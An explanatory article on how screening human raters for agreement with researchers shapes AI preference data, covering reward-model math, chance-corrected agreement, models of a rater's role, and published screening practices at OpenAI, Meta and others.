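# How screening raters for agreement with researchers shapes AI preference data

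## How human raters produce preference data

Preference data are records of which output a person judged best out of two or more from an AI model. Companies that build chat assistants collect many of these records and use them to train their models to give answers people like. The people who make the judgements are called raters, or in some published papers labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. Most are paid contractors, though some projects rely on volunteers.

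Some developers hire or keep only raters whose answers match the research team's often enough. This may be ordinary quality control, since it catches people who click without reading, but it may also change whose preferences the data contain, since a careful rater can fail by holding different values from the researchers. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing how a rater's choice is used to train a model and what it means for two people to agree.

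### From a choice to a trained model

In a hypothetical comparison, a user asks a chat assistant for a joke about a politician. Output X is a polite refusal, and output Y is a mild joke about the length of the politician's speeches. A rater reads the request and both outputs and picks the better one.

If the rater picks Y, the developer stores the request, the preferred output and the rejected output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this triple as the usual form of a preference dataset, though some datasets also hold rankings, scores or written critiques. The triple doesn't record who the rater was, why the rater chose Y, or how many other people would have chosen X. Developers ask for comparisons partly because, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

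The best-known account of what happens next comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They worked at OpenAI on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, with about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had picked using a screening test. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it had three steps:

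1. Raters wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Raters ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. To save time each rater ranked between four and nine outputs at once, and the researchers split every ranking into all its pairs, so that four outputs gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36. On these pairs they trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The number is higher for outputs that the raters would be likely to prefer.
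3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

In the last step, the reward model scored the training answers in place of the raters. Any regularity in the raters' choices, including one that came from how OpenAI had picked the raters, could therefore spread to prompts that no rater had seen. Some developers now skip the separate reward model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one alternative, direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the same kind of stored preference pairs.

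### Turning votes into a reward gap

The reward model's number usually rests on a formula for paired choices that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The formula assumes that each output has some hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring X to Y is X's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a reward, r, the formula becomes:

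P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_X − r_Y)))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Rewards of 0 and 1 give the same prediction as rewards of 10 and 11.

Inverting the formula turns a share of votes into a reward gap, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the joke, the gap in favour of Y is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 60% share gives 0.41, 90% gives 2.20 and 99% gives 4.60.

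Training finds these gaps by repeatedly adjusting the reward model to reduce a penalty. For each stored pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With a 70/30 split, a reward model that predicts an even split has an average penalty of 0.69. The average falls to its lowest possible value, 0.61, at a gap of 0.85. At a gap of 2.20 it rises to 0.76, because the 30 dissenting votes now carry large penalties. In practice a developer may have only one vote per pair, so the reward model has to learn the 70/30 split from many similar pairs.

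The gap measures how votes split, and they can split for different reasons. Each of the 100 raters might be close to indifferent and choose the joke seven times out of ten, or 70 might firmly want the joke and 30 firmly want the refusal. The formula returns 0.85 in both cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from raters who differ from one another does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends in part on which raters the developer sampled.

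Reinforcement learning then tends to magnify the majority's lead. Developers normally reward the language model for high scores and penalise it for drifting from its starting point. At the exact optimum of that trade-off, the odds of Y over X equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight on the drift penalty. With even starting odds, a score gap of 0.85 and a β of 0.2 (an invented but plausible figure), the odds are about 70 to 1. Real training runs do not reach the exact optimum, and β varies. Still, a model trained on a 70/30 split may well write the joke nearly every time, so which side of an even split the recorded votes fall on can matter a good deal.

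### Human ratings beside AI feedback

Developers increasingly use language models to make some of the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make, largely because it costs less. This practice is known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In a chapter on such feedback, Lambert puts the price of one human judgement in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, compared with less than one cent for a judgement from an AI model. In one variant, Constitutional AI, the judging model compares outputs against human-written principles. Another uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant kinds of feedback for training where correctness can't be checked automatically.

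Developers still use human comparisons. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic, that training has moved well beyond human feedback alone but that such feedback still plays "a central role". In its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions engaging workers through outside platforms for "preference selection" and other tasks. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from humans. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found only limited detail on how developers select and train their raters.

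Ziems and colleagues argue that using an AI judge moves the decision about whose preferences count from the raters to the judging model and whoever writes its instructions. The judge may also have systematic biases, and *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes to correct for them by combining a large set of AI judgements with a small set of human ones. The human judgements are then the standard for correcting the AI ones, so a skew in how the developer chose the raters would carry over into the corrected data.

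### Factual and contested comparisons

Automatic checks work well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can test whether an answer is right. Much of what developers still need people to judge is less clear-cut, and it helps to distinguish two kinds of comparison.

In a factual item, a user might ask what year the Berlin Wall fell, and the two outputs might differ only in that one gives 1989 and the other gives 1991. A rater who prefers the second has made a mistake that anyone can confirm with an encyclopedia.

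The joke about the politician is different. One careful rater may think an assistant used by supporters of every party should stay out of political humour, while another may find the joke harmless and the refusal preachy. More time or better information would probably not resolve the disagreement, because it is about what an assistant ought to do. A contested item is one on which careful, informed people disagree because their values or tastes differ.

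*Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats both kinds of disagreement as normal in preference data. Two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Lambert notes that a preferred output is only the best of those shown, all of which may contain errors.

Real comparisons often mix the two kinds. If the joke in output Y rests on a false claim about the politician's voting record, a rater who picks the refusal may be objecting to the falsehood or to the humour. The stored triple is the same in both cases. A developer who wants to know which it was has to ask raters for their reasons or write test items that isolate one issue at a time.

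### Agreement and chance

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people, such as two raters or a rater and a researcher, give the same answer. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. They compare this with an earlier project on summarising text, in which researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

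An agreement rate should be compared with the rate that guessing would produce. If two people each toss a coin to choose between X and Y, both will land on X about a quarter of the time and both on Y about a quarter of the time, so they will agree on about half the items without reading any of them. For a two-way choice in which each answer is equally common, an agreement rate of 60% is therefore only 10 percentage points above chance.

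Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, an agreement rate of 72.6% gives a kappa of about 0.45.

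The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If raters choose the output that declines on 90% of a set of safety items, two raters who tick "declines" on a random 90% of the items, without reading, will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Observed agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.44 on that set, compared with 0.80 on a balanced set.

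Neither figure shows why people disagree. If 95% of raters get the Berlin Wall item right, two raters picked at random will agree on it about 90% of the time. If the public splits 70 to 30 over the joke, two people picked at random will agree only 58% of the time, even if both read it carefully. Low agreement on a contested item is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

### Who is in the pool

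A dataset's target population is the group of people whose preferences it is meant to represent, such as a product's users or a country's adults. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) begins its criticisms of RLHF with the question "whose human feedback?" The people who give the feedback may differ from the target population because of how they were chosen, a difference called a selection effect.

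For example, suppose a town council wants to know whether residents would like the library to open on Sundays, and it surveys visitors on a Tuesday morning. If 40% of residents work on weekdays and 80% of them want Sunday opening, while only 30% of other residents do, overall support is 50%. The survey reaches almost nobody who works on weekdays, so it finds about 30% support, even though everyone answers honestly and the interviewer makes no errors. Surveying ten times as many Tuesday visitors would make the council more confident in that figure without correcting it.

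Preference data can be skewed in the same way without any screening. OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION began in 2022, drew on more than 13,000 volunteers. Ziems and colleagues report that 89.1% of its raters identified as male and that their median age was 26. The project recruited through an open call, which reached people who were already interested in AI.

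An agreement test adds a deliberate selection step. The research team answers a set of items to create reference answers. Candidate raters answer the same items, and the developer admits or keeps those who match at least a set number or share of the reference answers, called the threshold. On items like the one about the Berlin Wall, the test removes people who guess or do not check, and few would object. But on items like the joke, it can also penalize careful raters. If the team preferred the refusal, every candidate who preferred the joke loses a point.

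As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI-generated preferences have little noise but more bias. An agreement test is meant to reduce the noise in human data. Whether the bias stays low depends on how many contested items the test contains and how closely the researchers' answers to them match those of the target population.

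## Deciding whose judgement the data should record

Developers collect preference data for different purposes, so they have to decide what they want from raters before deciding how to test them. A bank training a customer-service assistant may want raters to apply the bank's own rules, and an agreement test could help by screening out careful raters who apply different ones. A company that wants its data to represent what its users like needs those raters' honest opinions, and the same test could bias the data by excluding them.

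In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to more cases, supply evidence about something the designers want to know, or hold some authority to decide how the system behaves. Coyne finds all three in published work, though developers seldom state which one they intend.

### Extending the designers' judgement

In the extension model, raters judge the cases that the designers have no time to judge. A rater should answer as the designers would, and if the designers later think an answer is wrong, they have no reason to defer to the rater. Examination boards similarly expect markers to apply the mark scheme, even when a marker thinks an essay deserves more credit than the scheme allows.

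In a passage that Coyne quotes, the researchers who built InstructGPT wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They had written the raters' instructions, and they answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They listed other influences, including the raters' own views and the customers whose prompts the raters judged. They claimed only that the method could align a model to a particular group of people for a particular use, not that researchers, raters or customers were the right source of preferences.

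The researchers' choices shaped the data through the instructions they gave raters. They told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two outputs in opposite orders without having changed their mind about either.

A company has good reasons to want this kind of control. If every rater applies one written policy in the same way, the model's behaviour becomes more predictable, and people who dislike it know whom to complain to. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends OpenAI's public document on model behaviour partly on the grounds that it helps people tell whether an unwelcome behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models would still need such a document, because intelligence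 alone does not settle trade-offs between values. When OpenAI announced the first version, it planned to use the document as guidelines for the people doing RLHF. Coyne adds that how a product talks affects its developer's reputation, and that keeping decisions with the developer ensures somebody answers for any harm.

Raters can apply another person's policy quite consistently if it is detailed enough. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call this prescriptive annotation and contrast it with descriptive annotation, in which raters report their own beliefs. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

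| What the raters received | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappa here is a version for more than two raters, and the figures imply that raters would have agreed by chance on roughly two thirds of the posts or slightly more. Raters were assigned to groups at random, so the rise to 93.7% very probably came from the guidelines and not from differences between the raters. A developer might therefore get much of the consistency it wants by writing better instructions before it rejects any raters. However, the experiment covered only one yes-or-no task, and it measured whether raters agreed with one another, so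 a misreading they all shared would have counted as agreement.

Extension works less well where the designers have written little down. Röttger and colleagues point out that no guidelines cover every case, and that raters use their own judgement in the remaining cases. The designers may also disagree with each other. Researchers on the earlier summarising project often did, so a rater who matched one of them perfectly could still have differed from another on many answers.

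There is also a political objection. Coyne warns that extension risks elitism and paternalism, because it leaves decisions that affect many people to a few designers. OpenAI concedes something similar in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), saying that if it alone set all the limits on its systems' behaviour, it would break its commitment to "avoid undue concentration of power". The usual reply is to publish the policy and perhaps let the public help write it. Publication alone gives outsiders no vote, but it lets them read and challenge the policy.

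An agreement test scores raters against the designers' answers, which Coyne treats as a clear sign that a developer is using the extension model. Candidates who dislike a written rule can still study it and pass, but if the reference answers rest on the researchers' unwritten tastes, candidates are most likely to pass if they already share those tastes. Coyne accepts that, under pure extension, one would expect the rater pool to lean towards people demographically similar to the designers.

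### Gathering evidence

In the evidence model, a rater's answer can give the designers a reason to change their minds. Coyne separates evidence about facts, such as whether an output is true, from evidence about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether most people would find an output offensive.

On factual questions, several mediocre judges can beat one good judge. If 11 raters each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time, which is better than a single researcher who is right 85% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. It depends on the mistakes being independent, so 11 raters who share a misconception are little better than one. A developer also gets no such benefit on any individual comparison for which it buys only one judgement, as the InstructGPT team did for most comparisons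 to save money.

Researchers usually know better than raters when they have checked an answer against a source, or when the question is about their own system. They have no obvious advantage on a medication dose, tax law in a country where none of them has lived, or the meaning of a word in a dialect they don't speak. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If a research team shared that tendency, the raters who understood the text best would score lower for disagreeing with the team's reference answers.

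For example, suppose a team's reference answers to a set of two-choice questions about drug interactions are right 80% of the time. A pharmacist who answers every question correctly will match only 80% of the reference answers and be rejected if the threshold is 85%, while a candidate who makes exactly the same mistakes as the team will match 100%. The value of an agreement test on facts therefore depends on how well the reference answers were checked, and a developer should recheck any question on which several strong candidates disagree with the reference answer.

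When the data is meant to record preferences, and the target population splits 70/30 over the joke about the politician, the data should show that split. A pollster who dropped respondents for disagreeing with the polling firm would not be measuring public opinion. Coyne advises against checking raters' answers here against either the designers' reference answers or other raters' answers. Röttger and colleagues explain that once a developer invites raters to be subjective, agreement between them can show at best how subjective the task is, not how well anyone performed it.

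This kind of evidence is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of beliefs on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters, and they mention a study that used 641 raters for 15 examples. At $1 a judgement, collecting 641 judgements on each of the roughly 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $21 million. A developer could spend less by reserving large samples for the contested items, or by pooling information across similar items and similar raters.

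Raters' answers may also be poor evidence of what anybody wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the raters whose answers were most inconsistent reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. One would expect smaller changes if the inconsistency were harmless noise. This supports screening raters for consistency, but not for agreement with researchers, because a person can hold a steady, considered view that the researchers reject.

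### Giving raters authority

In the authority model, raters' decisions bind the designers to some extent because of who the raters are, whether or not the decisions are right. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". The model is most attractive for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and which no fact or shared standard will settle. A developer has no expertise to appeal to on those questions, and the people the system will affect have some claim to a say. As OpenAI wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025), "no single person or institution" should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

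Signing up through a freelancing website does not give a contractor the right to decide how other people's assistants behave. Coyne suggests that a group of raters could gain some authority if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed to be bound by its decisions. It would presumably also help if the raters knew what their votes were for. Coyne gives the example of asking whether the system "should not be able to produce this output", which makes the consequence plain, unlike asking whether the output is offensive. Even then, the group's view of what counts as harmful must be a reasonable reading of the word.

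Coyne argues that raters can have authority of their own even though a developer recruits them, pays them and writes the questions, because governments often set up independent agencies and then keep out of their decisions. This seems right, but only if the developer also keeps out. Testing raters for agreement interferes with their decisions, and Coyne calls the combination of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". A court may dismiss a juror who cannot follow the evidence, but if it dismissed every juror who was likely to disagree with the judge, the verdict would add nothing to the judge's opinion.

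Even a properly chosen group could decide badly. A small group's verdict depends partly on luck. If half the population supports a proposal, support in a random group of 40 could easily fall anywhere between 35% and 65%. A majority may also outvote the people a decision affects most. The InstructGPT researchers suggested giving more weight to a minority group's preferences when a text affects that group disproportionately. A larger group would help with the first problem and a fairer voting rule with the second, but choosing raters who match the researchers' answers would fix neither.

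### Three items under each model

In the Berlin Wall item, one output makes a factual error by giving the date as 1991. Under extension, the designers presumably want the correct date, so they should choose raters who get the date right rather than raters who simply agree with them. The evidence model leads to the same conclusion. Authority has no role, because no group's judgement can make 1991 correct. An agreement test is sound here for any sensible purpose.

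However, the test item has to isolate the fact. Coyne discusses whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but Coyne assigns the question of whether an assistant should discuss it to the authority model. A fair factual item therefore shows two outputs that both answer the question, one correctly and one incorrectly.

Coyne describes a 2022 Google DeepMind project that asked raters whether outputs broke written safety rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into one company's shares. Output X explains why that is risky, and output Y tells the user to buy. Under extension, the designers can point to the wording of the rule that Y breaks, and they can fairly reject a candidate who has read the rule and still sees no breach.

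Under the evidence model, the answers also show how clear the rule is. If well-trained raters disagree about whether X is financial advice, the rule probably needs another sentence. Röttger and colleagues recommend treating such disagreement as a sign that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. A team that failed half the candidates would be assuming the first explanation without checking the second. Under the authority model, a representative group might decide whether to have the rule at all, but an individual rater who ignores it because they would like financial advice does not represent anyone.

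**The joke about the politician.** Under extension, a company may decide that its assistant does not joke about politicians. It should then write that down, and judging the joke becomes another case of applying a rule. Vaguer guidance may not settle the question. In 2023 OpenAI gave "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its advice to raters, but a joke about the length of someone's speeches arguably takes no position. Under the evidence model, the developer should record how the target population splits, and a test that removes raters on one side would distort the result. Under the authority model, a representative group would decide, and the researchers' answers would have no special standing.

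Coyne's recommendations for similar cases conflict here because the joke involves tone, offensiveness and political controversy. Tone is a matter for the designers, but offensiveness calls for evidence about community standards and political controversy calls for authority. Coyne proposes breaking the judgement into parts and collecting each separately, so a developer could ask one group whether the joke is offensive and another whether the assistant should do political humour at all. An agreement test makes sense for this item only after the developer has adopted a rule and is willing to acknowledge it as its own.

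### Quality control or substitution

Most employers test applicants, and a rater who cannot follow instructions wastes money and may teach a model to do harm. Defenders of screening can also say that critics wrongly treat the public's preferences as the alternative. The InstructGPT raters came through two contracting companies, were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and were mostly under 35, going by the 19 who answered a survey. Without its agreement tests, OpenAI would still have recorded the preferences of contractors, though a somewhat different group of them.

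This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks an unscreened pool is neutral, but it does not show that the test is harmless. A developer who sees that a pool has too few older people can give more weight to the ratings of those it does have. That correction is impossible if the test has removed the people who would have chosen the joke, and a table of the remaining raters' ages and nationalities may look the same as before.

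*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes RLHF as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, which may explain why both sides find their own view obvious. Moderators are supposed to apply the company's policy, so testing them against it is ordinary management. But a survey is meant to find out what people think, and removing respondents for their answers defeats that purpose. The same rater may do both jobs within an hour. The quality-control view seems right for checkable facts and published rules. When an item is contested and has no published rule, however, an agreement test replaces the raters' preferences with the developer's, even if the developer means well.

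### Describing one kind of data as another

The InstructGPT researchers said that their model followed the stated preferences of a specific group of people and not, as Chalkidis quotes them, "any broader notion of 'human values'". Most of the later documentation that Chalkidis reviewed avoids claiming to represent human values, but documents for Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen models make that claim. Chalkidis also finds that developers tend to present raters' choices as the source of a model's objectives, even though the developers' own guidelines and training heavily shape those choices.

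Suppose a developer's team prefers the refusal to the joke and screens raters for agreement with its own judgement. In the resulting data, 60% of votes favour the refusal, although 70% of the public would choose the joke. The developer then reports that "human raters preferred the refusal". This is true, but a reader will take it as a finding about people in general. Another company might train on the data to please its users and end up with an assistant that most of them find too cautious.

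Such a description also lets the developer shift blame to the raters when users complain. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", in which the developer appears to defer to independent people while keeping most of the control. Outsiders can rarely check the description. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model with fully open human preference data.

The opposite mistake is to tell raters little more than to judge whether outputs are "helpful" and "harmless". Some will then guess at company policy, some will give their own opinion and some will guess what most people think. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and finds signs of it in InstructGPT's instructions. Those instructions were longer, but they had raters decide borderline cases by which output they would personally rather receive from a customer assistant. This invites raters to apply their own preferences,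 although the project's researchers said they were aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. If a developer describes such a mixture of judgements as its policy, the model will follow that policy only some of the time.

### Choosing a model for each type of item

A developer can choose different roles for different parts of a dataset. Coyne recommends collecting data on each quality separately, which takes some extra computing. The table below applies this to agreement tests. Coyne associates reference answers mainly with extension, but the table allows them for facts if they rest on more than the researchers' opinion.

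| Type of item | What the raters are for | Use an agreement test? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact, such as a date | Evidence about the fact | Yes, with reference answers checked against a source |
| Specialist fact, such as a medication dose | Evidence from people with the right training | Yes, if outside specialists have checked the reference answers |
| Clear case under a written rule | Extension of the rule's author | Yes, after candidates have read the rule |
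| Case that trained raters read differently under a written rule | Extension of the rule's author | Not until the author has clarified the rule |
| House style, such as a formal or chatty tone | Extension of the developer | Yes, if the developer writes the style down and describes the data as its own |
| Offensiveness to a community | Evidence about that community's views | No; test only attention and comprehension |
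| Contested political choice with no written rule, such as the joke | Authority of a representative group, or evidence about the target population's preferences | No; test only attention and comprehension |
| Item that mixes a fact with a contested choice | Depends on the part | Only on the factual part, after splitting the item |

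## Setting an agreement test: what developers have done

A developer building an agreement test has to decide who writes the reference answers, which items candidates see, how many matches to require, and whether to keep testing raters after hiring them. Developers have made these decisions quite differently, and each one affects which careful raters fail.

Most of the detailed public accounts date from 2019 to 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described how they chose raters for some of their early models, but Chalkidis found little or nothing about this in their later documents. The companies may have changed their methods since then.

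### Who writes the reference answers

In 2019 OpenAI left most of this work to a contractor, Scale AI, which supplied the raters and ran the quality checks (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). OpenAI's researchers were training GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful tone and to summarise Reddit posts. They gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had answered themselves. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, who answered a large number of items. Where several of them agreed, Scale used their answer as the reference answer, and it removed freelancers who did badly on those items. It checked raters against the researchers' answers only some of the time.

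Each item had four options, so a rater who guessed would match a researcher 25% of the time. Two researchers who later labelled a sample of items agreed about 60% of the time. The raters matched them much less often, though the published figures conflict. The main text gives agreement between researchers and raters as 38% for the cheerful stories and 46% for the summaries. A table in the appendix gives 44% and 38% instead, and lists the main text's figures as agreement between raters.

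The finished summarising model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts, and the raters liked its summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters had not been judging the quality the researchers had in mind. They suspected that some raters mainly checked whether a summary copied the post, which is a quick way to check that it is accurate. If the trusted raters took the same shortcut, other raters who took it would have agreed more often with Scale's reference answers.

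In OpenAI's next summarising project, the researchers supplied the reference answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) define the goal as summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and say they hired raters because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. They first compared many summaries, then hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them and wrote instructions for a larger group.

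New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. On some items they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers. They gave these raters feedback throughout the project and dismissed the lowest performers.

This change was sensible for a project that openly extends its researchers' judgement. Comparing raters with researchers catches a shortcut that all the raters share, which comparing raters with one another cannot do. However, it makes the test only as good as the researchers' own answers, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with one another.

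### When the researchers disagree

On one set of two-way comparisons in the 2020 project, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors were 2 and 4 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed.

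Disagreement among researchers limits how high a rater can reasonably score. Suppose each researcher independently follows the team's majority view on every pair of summaries with the same probability. For two researchers to agree 73% of the time, that probability must be about 84% (0.84 × 0.84 plus 0.16 × 0.16). A rater who always gave the majority view would then match any one researcher only about 84% of the time, and would usually fail an 85% threshold if a single researcher wrote the reference answers.

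A developer can raise the limit by having several researchers vote. On the same assumptions, the majority vote of three researchers would match the team's view about 93% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar effect among raters. Agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77% when they used the most common answer from three raters instead of one rater's answer.

However, voting only helps if the researchers' disagreements are mostly mistakes. If one researcher consistently prefers short summaries and two prefer thorough ones, the vote removes the first researcher's view from the reference answers. A candidate who also prefers short summaries will lose points, even though one of the researchers would agree with them.

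Discussion has a similar problem. The 95% figure could mean that one researcher pointed out an error the other had missed, in which case the agreed answer is better than either person's first guess. It could also mean that the team adopted a convention, such as preferring thorough summaries, or that one colleague was more persuasive. Candidates who took no part in the discussion cannot know about a convention unless someone writes it down.

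A developer could record the reason for each answer that needed discussion. If the reason is a fact, the team can check it, and if it is a rule, the team can add it to the instructions. An item tests taste if the only reason anyone can give is "we prefer this one".

Another approach is to test candidates only on items where the researchers already agree. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, a 2023 project at Meta, four researchers chose between pairs of outputs, and the test used ten items on which all four had made the same choice. Candidates had to match more than 85% of the answers, or at least nine of the ten.

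A test limited to items on which the researchers agree unanimously can still include items that divide other people. Suppose 90% of a company's employees would prefer the refusal to the joke about the politician, while 70% of the public would choose the joke. Four employees picked at random would all prefer the refusal about two thirds of the time (0.9 to the fourth power is 0.66), and the item would then pass as having a clear answer. To find contested items, a developer has to ask people who differ from the researchers.

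### Choosing the items

The raters for InstructGPT had to judge a much wider range of text than the summarising raters, including some on controversial subjects. Ouyang and colleagues wanted raters who were "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups" and good at spotting potentially harmful outputs. They assessed candidates in four ways:

1. **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked which prompts and outputs were sensitive, and the researchers compared the marks with their own. Sensitive text was anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political text.
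2. **Ranking outputs.** Candidates ranked several outputs by overall quality, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. **Writing answers.** Candidates answered a small set of sensitive prompts that called for some nuance, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. **Describing their own knowledge.** Candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

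The first two are agreement tests, but the first tests whether raters recognize sensitive material and the second tests which outputs they prefer. Two people who disagree about whether an assistant should joke about politicians can both see that the joke is political, so either could flag it correctly. If they have to rank the joke against a refusal, one of them has to lose a point. A developer can therefore test whether raters notice sensitive material without asking which output they prefer.

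Even flagging depends partly on background. A candidate who flags an insult that the researchers don't recognise would lose a point, which is a drawback if the team wants raters who understand groups other than its own.

The fourth criterion was meant to help with this. The team said it could not legally hire people based on demographic traits, so it asked candidates what they knew about what offends different groups. The question has no reference answer, so a candidate could get credit for knowledge the researchers lacked. However, the candidates were assessing themselves and may have overestimated what they knew. A person can also understand what offends a group without sharing its preferences, so a team chosen this way would not necessarily represent those groups.

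Meta's report on its chat model, *Llama 2* (2023), describes a longer process with four tests. Candidates first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions, covering sensitive topics, ranking answers and two pieces of writing. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions, and Meta compared their responses with those of its own team. In the last, they had to write answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts.

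Meta describes the third test as measuring alignment with its "quality assessment criteria", but candidates passed by agreeing with the team's "preferences". The two may differ, since a candidate can follow every written criterion without sharing the team's preference for, say, a friendlier tone. The report does not explain how Meta combined team members' responses.

It is also unclear whether everyone who judged outputs for Llama 2 took these tests. Meta says it used the tests to select raters for its "different data collection tasks", which may well include preference data. Chalkidis takes the tests to have been for the people who wrote example answers, and considers it unknown whether the people who compared outputs took them too.

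The form of the question also matters. Scale's raters first scored outputs from 1 to 10, but two good raters could use the scale differently, and the scores drifted as the model changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, a rater could also do well on the quality checks by giving nearly everything a 7. Choosing the best of several outputs avoids these problems, but it forces raters to weigh one fault against another. If one summary is inaccurate and another leaves out the main point, two honest raters may rank them differently even though they see the same faults.

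Ziegler and colleagues suggested instead that raters describe what is wrong with a summary. Two people might disagree about which problem is most serious but still accept that the other has found a real one. In an agreement test, these descriptions would separate candidates who miss an error from those who notice it but consider it less serious.

### Setting the threshold

The published thresholds vary a good deal:

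| Project | Test items | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising project, 2020 (Stiennon and colleagues) | Choices between two summaries | A minimum for agreement, with no figure given |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | Flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs | About 75% on each, plus 6 out of 7 for written answers |
| Llama 2, 2023, second test (*Llama 2*) | 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing | 80%, plus 4 out of 5 for written answers |
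| Llama 2, 2023, third test (*Llama 2*) | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | More than 26 matches, or at least 87% |
| Instruction Backtranslation, 2023 | Ten choices on which four researchers were unanimous | More than 85%, or at least nine matches |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because they depend on how hard the items are and how many options each one has. Getting 85% on items that four researchers found easy may take less skill than getting 75% on items that divide them. The researchers in OpenAI's 2019 project agreed on 61% or 62% of four-way choices, and those in the 2020 project agreed on 73% of two-way choices. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.48 or 0.49 for the first group and 0.46 for the second, so the two teams agreed among themselves to roughly the same degree.

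Candidates can also score well on a flagging test by always giving the most common answer. If a quarter of the texts were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would match 75% of the reference answers. Ouyang and colleagues do not report what share of their test items was sensitive, so the 75% cutoff could have been easy or hard to reach. A developer should work out what a candidate could score without reading the texts, and should probably count missed sensitive texts separately from false alarms.

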